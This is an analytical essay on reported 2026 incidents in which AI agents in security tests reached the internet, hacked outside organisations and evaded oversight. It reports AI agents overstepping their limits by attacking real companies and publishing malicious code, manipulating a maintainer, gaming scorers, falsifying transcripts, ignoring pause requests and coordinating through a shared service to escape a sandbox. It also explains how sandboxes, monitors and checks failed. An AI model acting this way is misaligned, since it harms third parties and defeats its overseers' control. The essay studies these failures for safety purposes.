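Besides the maintainer, the agent contacted other people directly and tried to get their AI coding assistants to act on its behalf. It considered taking on a new identity and continuing. Some later agents working on the same exercise found and used accounts an earlier one had left behind. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

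AISI found no evidence that anyone had come to harm, though some of the agents' actions had limited effects. It had not told the agents to deceive anyone, or told them not to. It called the behaviour the clearest real-world example of such risks it had seen. In several cases, it wrote, "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because vigilant people had stopped the agents and no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

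No agent escaped its sandbox, and AISI saw none try to, so the incident is only indirect evidence about escape. An agent did try to manipulate a person whose consent it needed, as the escape argument predicts, but it sought that consent to finish a hacking exercise. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to saying that the AI had "gone rogue" because that could obscure the human decisions that made the incident possible.

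### What the agent took the maintainer to be

The agent had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI wrote in August that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world. It also warned that it had seen only a few events under very specific conditions, and couldn't tell how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere.

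AISI's researchers then tried to find out what difference the agent's beliefs had made. On long tasks, an agent works partly from a written summary of its earlier work. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. They let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation with no internet connection, and separately asked it about the situation.

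With about four factual additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside the task. With sixteen, it still went ahead in every run the researchers observed. They then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs.

The AI's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of argument that plainly didn't support their conclusion, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI from signs that the maintainer used AI tools. All the faulty arguments they found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

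They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six models in 8 per cent or fewer. It is hard to infer real-world rates from these results, because GPT-6 Astra usually said that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and Anthropic's newer models, which behaved much better, were also more likely to suspect that they were being tested. The evidence about the models' reasoning comes from what they wrote while working and from their answers to questions, and neither necessarily reflects what drove their actions.

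The maintainer faced the same pressure whatever the agent believed. For anyone in a similar position, correcting the agent's mistake may not be enough to make it stop.

### When the system can ask somebody else

The maintainer could read the code, however many false identities vouched for it. Under Yudkowsky's rules, a gatekeeper can't make that kind of check. Reading the code gives the same protection as a proof checker, in a weaker form, because a person can miss a well-hidden flaw. A gatekeeper who has to judge whether an AI would behave well after release has nothing comparable to inspect.

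The refusal protected the project because the agent's change needed approval. The agent could still approach other people, and how much that matters depends on how many of them could have granted its request.

Suppose that each person the system approaches has a 1 per cent chance of giving way, and that they decide independently. If the system needs two particular people to agree, its chance of success is one in 10,000. If it can approach a hundred people and needs only one to agree, its chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The same calculation applies if it asks a single gatekeeper on a hundred different days, provided that each day's decision is independent of the others.

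Real gatekeepers don't decide independently. An argument that works on one engineer may well work on a colleague with the same training, so requiring a second signature adds less protection than it would if their decisions were independent. By the same reasoning, an argument that has failed on fifty engineers will probably fail on the next fifty. Even so, requiring two people to agree, both of whom can check what they are approving, seems more worthwhile than searching for one person whom nobody could persuade. The rule only works if nobody else, such as a night janitor with a phone, can let the AI out.

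A persuasive system also has to be able to reach people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that many of the platforms where an AI might find an audience check who is trying to use them. In the thought experiment, the system is sealed off and can talk only to its gatekeeper, so it stays confined if the gatekeeper refuses. AISI's agent could write to strangers without first persuading anyone to let it out, because its operators had connected it to the internet before the exercise began.

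## Internet access that operators gave or left open

The second premise of the escape argument is that operators try to confine the system. This is no longer true of most AI products, though it is still true of much testing. But in July 2026 Anthropic found that some agents that were supposed to be offline during testing had been connected to the internet.

### How connection became normal

In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins for its chatbot ChatGPT, which until then could draw only on its training and whatever the user typed. One plugin let it browse the web and another let it run code. Outside companies built others that let it search for flights or fill a grocery basket. OpenAI let the browser read web pages but not submit forms, and gave the computer that ran the model's code no internet access.

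Later products did more and needed wider access. In October 2024 Anthropic released a trial version of computer use, a feature that let its model Claude operate an ordinary computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic had kept the model off the internet while training it for this, and advised customers to limit which websites it could visit. Claude Code, an agent for programmers, followed in February 2025. It runs on the programmer's own machine, where it can read files, execute commands and use accounts the programmer has already logged in to.

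An agent set up this way has roughly the same permissions as the employee who started it, often without anyone having decided that it should. Setting up a separate account with narrower permissions takes work, and the job stops whenever the agent needs a permission that nobody has granted. Approving every action by hand is also slow. Claude Code now has an auto mode in which, according to Anthropic, a classifier checks each proposed action and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The agent can then try something else, and the user has to make a decision only after three blocked actions in a row.

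Operators have a commercial reason to connect agents, because an agent that can find a customer's record, correct it and send the confirmation saves far more work than one that can only explain how. Anthropic also gave a safety reason when it launched computer use, arguing that it was better to meet the problems while models were fairly weak than to wait and connect models only once they were much more dangerous. This argument holds if defences improve about as fast as the models do.

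In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that it wasn't keeping up. Anthropic later wrote that its exposure had been growing faster than its defences, partly because it was using autonomous agents on a scale that its usual access controls and monitoring weren't built for. It gave no figures for that use. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing connections by default.

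The gains from AI may make laboratories reluctant to restrict their agents. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't tell how much the gains depend on giving agents wide access. But a laboratory that credits its agents with even part of such a speed-up has a strong reason not to disconnect them from the internet while its competitors' agents stay connected.

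### Three organisations outside the exercise

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own security tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic grouped these six runs into three incidents, which affected three organisations. It published its findings on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest incident.

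All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. They did have access, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew this. The instructions set no limits on where a model could look for the flag, and the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

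Four of the six runs were part of the incident that Anthropic judged most serious in July. The exercise involved a fictional company with almost the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its intended target, came across the real company online and attacked that instead. It obtained login details and several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive of the four runs, which Anthropic described more fully in September, the agent downloaded every user's email address, copied users' chat histories and deleted an account. It stopped when the company's system no longer responded.

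In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The agent intended the package for a fictional company, but fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to inspect them, which probably greatly limited the damage. Even so, one firm's inspection system exposed its own login details, and the agent, which hadn't known the firm existed when it published the package, used them to get into the firm's live database.

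The remaining incident involved a research model that Anthropic hadn't released. The machine it was supposed to attack was configured to shut down after 24 hours, and did so partway through the run. While looking for its target, the model scanned roughly 9,000 other systems and broke into one company's. It downloaded files and installed a remote-control program. Later it recognised that the company was real, and stopped.

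Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total covers every run in which a model could have got online, whether or not it did, so this figure isn't the chance that an agent will misuse an open connection. The rate may have been much higher among the runs that did get online. Laboratories also repeat these tests many thousands of times, so even an event this rare will probably happen eventually.

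In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed, including one with a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to quit didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also found an open route to the internet, took control of an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information.

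Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from training and testing and found no other case as serious. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The finding therefore depends on how well one Claude model can recognise misconduct by another.

### An operational failure or a misbehaving model

In July Anthropic argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they were in a simulation and asked them to break into something. The models used only basic techniques, pursued no aim beyond the exercise and did not try to copy themselves. Axios has since added a correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, saying that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their test environment.

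Opus 4.7's behaviour is hard to fit into that account. In all four of its runs, it recognised that the company was real and carried on. If a security tester hired to attack a practice network ended up in a stranger's customer records because of the client's mix-up, the tester would still be responsible for deciding to keep going.

Anthropic largely accepted this objection in September. It regretted making such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed. It now attributed the incidents partly to the models' recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, which led them to explain away evidence that the target was real.

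Opus 4.7 had assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the company's site was reachable from the exercise network and the name matched. In one experiment, Anthropic replayed parts of the run and changed what the model saw to test how it had interpreted its access.

| What Anthropic added | Replays in which the model acted on the real company's site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was a real business, several years old | 67% |
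| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operators prohibiting access | 0% |

After the notice, nearly all the remaining activity was limited to reading pages or data. The replays can't reproduce the original run exactly, but they suggest that a clear prohibition from the operators might have prevented the incident. That supports part of Anthropic's first explanation, but it doesn't excuse the model, which had treated its ability to reach a system as permission to attack it.

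Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models may also be at fault, since the incidents required both an open connection and a model that would misuse it. But only the open connection is relevant to whether the operators had confined the system.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR's researchers would have the same access as employees to internal systems for safety reviews. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings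 on the incidents, so most of what the public knows about them comes from the company that ran the tests and built the models.

### A sandbox that wasn't sealed

The models were already on the internet when they broke into other organisations' systems. No model had persuaded a gatekeeper to connect it or defeated a barrier keeping it offline, so none of this required outwitting Anthropic.

Anthropic had meant to confine the models, but it conceded in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It said it had also needed explicit limits in the instructions, a way to verify that a sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a run. Its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. The second premise, that the operators try to confine the system, was therefore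 true of these tests. But the confinement was never in place, so the incidents show little about whether the models could have reasoned their way out.

The route to the internet varied. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the agent's own environment had a direct connection, which operators could have discovered by trying to load a web page from there. Mythos 5 got online with login details it found inside the exercise. The research model went through the practice machines it had been assigned to attack, which had internet access, and the early Opus 4.6 found the same route. In those last two incidents, operators who checked only from the agent's starting point might have found nothing wrong.

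To be sure such an environment is sealed, operators have to check every machine and account the agent might take control of. A more capable agent can take control of more of them, so a sandbox that seemed sealed for last year's model may not be sealed for this year's. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and a weaker agent might never have found the opening or achieved anything with it. The agents didn't have to outthink their operators to get online, but an unskilled system might not have done the same damage.

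Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment has no internet access. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision, before a series of tests begins, and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If a description is false, the model has no rule to follow, and it may take the mistake as evidence that the internet it can see is part of the simulation. An instruction still applies when the sandbox fails, but it works only if the model obeys it.

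### Granted, left open, or reached through somebody else

Operators can give an agent access to a system or leave the system open by mistake. An agent can also get in through another party's systems. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of access | Example | What removing it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | A hotel gives an agent its booking system so that the agent can answer guests. | The hotel withdraws the access and loses the work that depended on it. |
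| Left open by mistake | A test machine that everyone believes is offline has a working connection. | The operators have to discover the mistake. Correcting it costs little, because nobody wanted the connection. |
| Reached through another party | An agent comes across a supplier's password and uses it to enter the supplier's records. | The supplier has to change the password. The agent's operators can only stop the agent from using it. |

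AISI granted internet access in its summer 2026 test. Anthropic notes that such access was then standard in AISI's security tests but no longer is. In Anthropic's own tests, the internet connection was a mistake. Mythos 5 entered the security firm's database through another party's systems, using login details that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had given it or knew about. An agent can move from one kind of access to another within a single run, as Mythos 5 did.

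Much of the advice about controlling agents concerns access that operators have granted. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Chan (2026) quoted Kok Tin Gan, a co-founder of the security company NyxLab, as saying that the task is increasingly to govern what authority an AI has and which of its actions need approval. An operator can do that with a list of the agent's accounts and permissions, but the list won't include a connection that nobody knows about or a password that another company has left exposed.

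Such mistakes don't seem unusual. After the July disclosure, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. Among runs inside its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used to get past the intended limits, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. One company's automated search of its own records can't show how common either problem is across the industry.

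Anthropic's rules for testers don't apply to customers using its ordinary products. These customers often need the AI to have internet access, so preventing harm depends more on the products' safeguards. Anthropic tested how those safeguards would have handled the three incidents from its July disclosure. The hacking filters would have stopped all three almost immediately, probably because they block hacking exercises in general. Auto mode would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's figure may be so low because its run closely resembled an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is supposed to allow.

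## Isolation that AI agents broke: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The agents in Anthropic's incidents got online because nobody had blocked their access to the internet. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, agents that OpenAI had deliberately cut off from the internet got out by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, and then broke into another company. Of the public cases, this one bears most directly on the hacking half of the fourth premise, the claim that a confined system can find a flaw and get out without anyone's consent.

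### From a training run to Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. It used reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts its weights to favour whatever scored well. In many of the training environments, OpenAI didn't give agents internet access or a way to communicate with one another. But it wanted them to be able to install software packages, the ready-made components that programmers build on, so it let the sandboxes connect to a shared service on its own network. That service supplied the packages and could reach the internet to fetch them.

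According to OpenAI's later reconstruction, an agent used this service on 12 May to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May an agent used the service to reach the internet. Agents left more notes telling one another how to do the same, and a month later some of them gained administrator control of the service. By 4 July they were using it so heavily that it stopped working.

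OpenAI's security team closed the known route to administrator control and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent exchanging messages and going online, but the people who dealt with the outage didn't realise how significant that was. On 7 July, OpenAI allowed its security tests to resume.

Within a day, agents were communicating again and had found a new way onto the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the main message board to a single agent that got stuck on its task on 8 July and asked the others for ideas. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, and the instructions allowed each agent to attack a practice program only through one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that couldn't solve theirs looked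 for other ways to get a passing score.

On 9 July one agent took over a test environment run by a customer of another cloud company, which gave the agents a base outside OpenAI's network. The next day an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed online. Early on 11 July agents took private data from a Hugging Face server, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's machines. On 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They took a limited amount of private data, obtained login details for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, and copied some private test material to a public page. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.

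From 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network. By 19 July they had full administrator control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers OpenAI used for experiments. That day a security alert flagged unusual activity, and OpenAI began stopping the tests. The software developer Simon Willison compiled a timeline from a talk OpenAI's staff gave in August. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the compromised login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

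OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face made the attack public. Its first statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026), described agents escaping during a single test. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Only in August did it reveal that agents had been getting online since May, and it published its full technical report on 26 August. According to OpenAI, the agents didn't affect its products or its customers' data.

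### What outsiders could check

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, nearly every agent active on the board joined in. But OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never used the board. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

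The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model, but the investigators write that, apart from the redactions they point out, it cut nothing important to their conclusions. They couldn't run the research model and worked from records OpenAI supplied.

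Those records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. The investigators caught the model making several mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, though the cases the investigators found were obvious tests.

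So the totals are approximate. The break-in is better established, because Hugging Face detected it on its own servers before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. The takeover of the research cluster and nearly everything before July are known from OpenAI's account, which outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike helped to check. The agreement between OpenAI and the investigators also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards from the inquiry. OpenAI writes that it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but no outsider has published an assessment of how hard it was to break. That is a serious gap for the fourth premise, because escaping a weak sandbox is much less impressive than escaping a strong one.

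### One service between the agents and the internet

Even so, the incident supports the old assumption better than the cases where operators had granted access or left it open. OpenAI had deliberately isolated these agents, and they got past the isolation without human direction. Covino and colleagues call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models autonomously compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish. Anthropic's earliest incident came about six months earlier, but Anthropic discovered it only afterwards, and its agent had found a route that should have been closed.

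What happened after the repair in July is better evidence than the first breach. OpenAI's engineers had closed the routes they understood, and agents found another in about a day. This supports Yudkowsky's warning that blocking one route leaves the others open. But the engineers had put the same kind of service back in the same place, so the next flaw could again give agents a way out.

The agents' sandboxes could connect to a service that could connect to the internet, so a single piece of software separated them from the outside world. The case therefore doesn't prove that agents can cross from one disconnected machine to another. Yudkowsky and Soares expected operators to leave this kind of channel open for useful work. An operator could instead load a fixed set of packages into each sandbox in advance and connect it to nothing except the model. Some agents would then fail at tasks that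 needed a package nobody had foreseen, but they would have no shared service to attack and would need a flaw in the sandbox itself to escape.

OpenAI also ran the tests without many of the safeguards on its public products. It later built a test to measure how often a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure during the same exercises. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of the public version of ChatGPT.

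That is a large improvement, but in what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, and laboratories run enormous numbers of agents. Suppose 1 agent in 100 would attack the infrastructure under test conditions, and 1 in 10,000 with the product's safeguards. A batch of 20,000 agents with those safeguards would still contain about two that attacked it.

Agents also broke through technical limits when their task wasn't hacking. OpenAI found that one agent, which was supposed to recreate a software package, exploited an unknown flaw in its testing interface, copied the original and submitted the copy. Security tests may make such behaviour far more common, but operators who don't run them can't rule it out.

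### A crowd of copies

Vinge and Yudkowsky imagined a mind, or a whole civilisation, that thinks much faster than its keepers. OpenAI's agents had a different advantage in being able to build on one another's discoveries. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. Agents specialised, handed unfinished work to others with more time left, and sometimes risked failing their own task to run experiments that could teach the group something.

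A simplified calculation shows how much sharing can matter. Suppose that getting out takes three discoveries, and that each agent has a 1 per cent chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone has one chance in a million of making all three. Among 1,200 agents that can't communicate, the chance that at least one gets out is 1 − (1 − 0.01³)^1200, or about 0.12 per cent. If the agents share what they find, the three discoveries can come from different agents. The chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.99^1200, and the chance that the group makes all three is above 99.99 per cent.

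The real benefit must be smaller, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so 1,200 of them amount to fewer than 1,200 independent attempts. OpenAI's agents also got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause. Individual agents still made important discoveries. For example, one agent found the Hugging Face login details and also worked out how to get the first private data from the company's server.

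The agents' experience fits Robin Hanson's view that progress depends on many small insights from a large community. But here the community consisted almost entirely of copies of two models, all started by one laboratory. Many copies of a system well short of superintelligence may be enough to defeat containment if they can communicate.

Containment therefore includes keeping agents apart as well as offline. OpenAI had meant to do both, but the agents used the same shared service to get around both restrictions.

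### Barriers broken and barriers missing

Several other models made headlines in 2026 for escaping from tests, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It broke out of its sandbox in a test that Anthropic described in April, but a simulated user had explicitly told it to try. It emailed the researcher and then, as Futurism reported, posted about its success on several obscure public websites without being asked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* attributes this behaviour to an earlier version of the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the model had not fully escaped containment, because its weights were on a separate system that it hadn't shown it could reach.

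Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, hacked another company during a test after Irregular, which had also built Anthropic's test environment, mistakenly gave the model internet access. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). The model altered the hacked company's internal systems, according to a news agency report in Shepparton News, *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*, but Irregular denied that the incident was a sandbox escape and said it was the same problem that Anthropic had already disclosed.

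The barrier was missing again when Frontier Security, a security research firm, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Next Web (2026) reported that a misconfiguration had left the sandbox's internet access open. K3 went online and found the answers to its exercise, but did not hack anyone. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* pointed out that the firm tested the publicly available version, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had been testing unreleased models or had lowered the safeguards.

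| Case | Barrier to the internet | Had anyone told it to get out? | Did it hack an outside organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Broken | No | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Broken | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's four testing incidents | Missing | No | Yes |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Missing | No | Yes |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Missing | No | No |

Only OpenAI's agents broke a barrier without instructions to do so and then attacked somebody else. The evidence that a confined system will hack its way out without being told to therefore comes largely from one developer and mainly from one model. METR has counted 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but its count includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions without leaving a sandbox.

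Frontier Security concluded from the K3 test that if a path to the internet exists, "a sufficiently capable agent will find it". This claim is close to the fourth premise but easier to defend, because it assumes a path exists. Arguably, an unknown software flaw is also a path, and OpenAI left one open without knowing it, just as Irregular had. The practical difference is that operators can check for an open connection, but those checks will not reveal an unknown flaw, which the operators have to find before their agents do. OpenAI now uses its own models to attack its test environments continuously in search of such flaws, so the environments' safety will depend partly on whether those models are as good at finding flaws as the ones it is trying to confine.

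### Two pauses and a possible investigation

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened security. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold. Experts had told the magazine that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI designed its new network controls so that breaking into one component would no longer be enough to reach the internet.

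Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took the pause as a positive sign. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) quotes her as arguing that the aim should be "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. It is unclear whether laboratories will take that time when competitors don't. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) also reports that some researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

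A similar but smaller incident followed in September. A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models a second time. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. OpenAI was still upgrading some of its research systems in late August, so the new controls may not yet have covered the system involved.

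KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed the training. If OpenAI can train its most advanced models offline, it could probably have done so before its agents exploited their connection in the summer, though perhaps more slowly. The dilemma between safety and usefulness will be harder to avoid once such a model is a product, because many customers will want it to be online.

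Another incident from before the Hugging Face attack came to light in September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the Australian government's disclosure that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare statistics portal in June and reached non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised how OpenAI had responded.

American law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Covino and colleagues think that the attack fell below the reporting thresholds in state laws such as California's, and that even a reportable incident would have required little more than a summary. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described misconfigured sandboxes as "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations.

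The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October for more information about their incidents, and that lawyers soon disputed whether the Act covered the incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

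The legal dispute is about the Act's research exemption. Both companies' agents got into other organisations' systems during internal tests, before anyone had deployed the agents for customers. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

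## Whether escape requires being smarter than the overseers

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet almost eight weeks before an alert led the company to stop them. The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that staff had noticed the agents misbehaving more than once and had let the tests go on. The third premise of the escape argument would lead one to expect that the agents had outwitted the people in charge, but an agent doesn't need to outwit people who can see what it is doing and leave it running.

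### Four meanings of "outthink"

An AI could escape oversight without being smarter than its overseers. It might outthink them in every way, but it might instead just know a lot about the safeguards, happen to notice that one was missing, or act when no one was watching.

The third premise, that the system reasons better than its operators do, could refer to any of these advantages. Only being better at reasoning in general requires superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. A system can be better than its overseers in one field, such as computer security, and worse in most others, as chess programs are. Noticing one thing the overseers missed requires even less, because a system can do it without being more skilled than they are. Acting while nobody is watching requires no advantage in reasoning.

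Operators would also respond to each advantage differently. If an AI is expert in security, they can hire experts of their own or have AI models attack their systems first. A second barrier protects them if they have overlooked a hole in the first, and keeping someone on watch prevents an AI from exploiting times when nobody is monitoring it. An AI that was better than its operators at everything might defeat all of these measures, which is why the early writers concentrated on that case.

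The 2026 disclosures contain no clear case of an AI that was smarter than its overseers. OpenAI's agents showed expertise by finding and combining previously unknown flaws within about a day of the July repair. Few engineers could have done it so quickly, though OpenAI's engineers had other work and weren't making thousands of attempts. The agents in Anthropic's July disclosure showed much less expertise. They used basic techniques and came across connections that two companies had overlooked, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened.

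The agents reasoned badly in some respects. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of the main message board's creation, OpenAI's agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They thought this wasn't enough because they had read that the scorer would also check how they got the answer, but the version OpenAI used didn't. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about this nonexistent check, and the attack did not improve their scores. Mythos 5 made a stranger mistake in Anthropic's test before it published its malicious package. It took the 2026 date on the computers it could see as proof that the whole environment was staged.

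These mistakes show that an agent can badly misjudge its situation and still break into a company, so a successful break-in is weak evidence of better reasoning overall. The mistakes don't prove that the agents were worse reasoners than their operators, because clever people make similar ones and the agents had based their guess about the scorer on a published description of the test.

### What the overseers saw

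OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI noticed their agents' misconduct at very different speeds.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest known misconduct | 8 May (a failed attempt to get online) | January | 25 July |
| First sign that staff noticed | Late May | 23 July | 28 July |
| What led to the discovery | A security alert on 19 July | A search of old records | A security alert |
| How the activity ended | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July | Nobody intervened during the runs | AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert |

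OpenAI had the most warning. One of its teams saw an agent going online, and a month later, on 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. According to OpenAI, the staff who responded traced the activity to a security test and saw that agents were using a shared service to leave messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised against stopping the test, saying there was no need. Two weeks later, agents were taking data from Hugging Face.

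After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI repaired the service. The leaders handling that incident didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, although the people who answered the June alert had seen the messages. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found out that its own agents had carried out the attack.

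IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a firm that advises security teams, focuses on these missed warnings and on gaps in how OpenAI monitored its research. Willison (2026) is more forgiving, and understands how a company might miss a tiny subset of its agents leaving one another messages on an internal server. That is a fair defence of the first few weeks, but it is harder to apply after 27 June, when the difficulty was deciding that the messages mattered rather than finding them.

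OpenAI also had software that might have made the decision easier. Chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works, along with its actions, and flag signs of trouble. The company ran them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

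That estimate is probably somewhat generous. OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise this sort of behaviour after studying the incident, so the monitor it describes is better than the one it could have switched on in July. An alert would also have gone to an organisation that had already seen one in June and carried on. The June test continued because the default was to keep going unless somebody found a reason to stop. Since then, OpenAI has changed the rule for the most severe alerts, and staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

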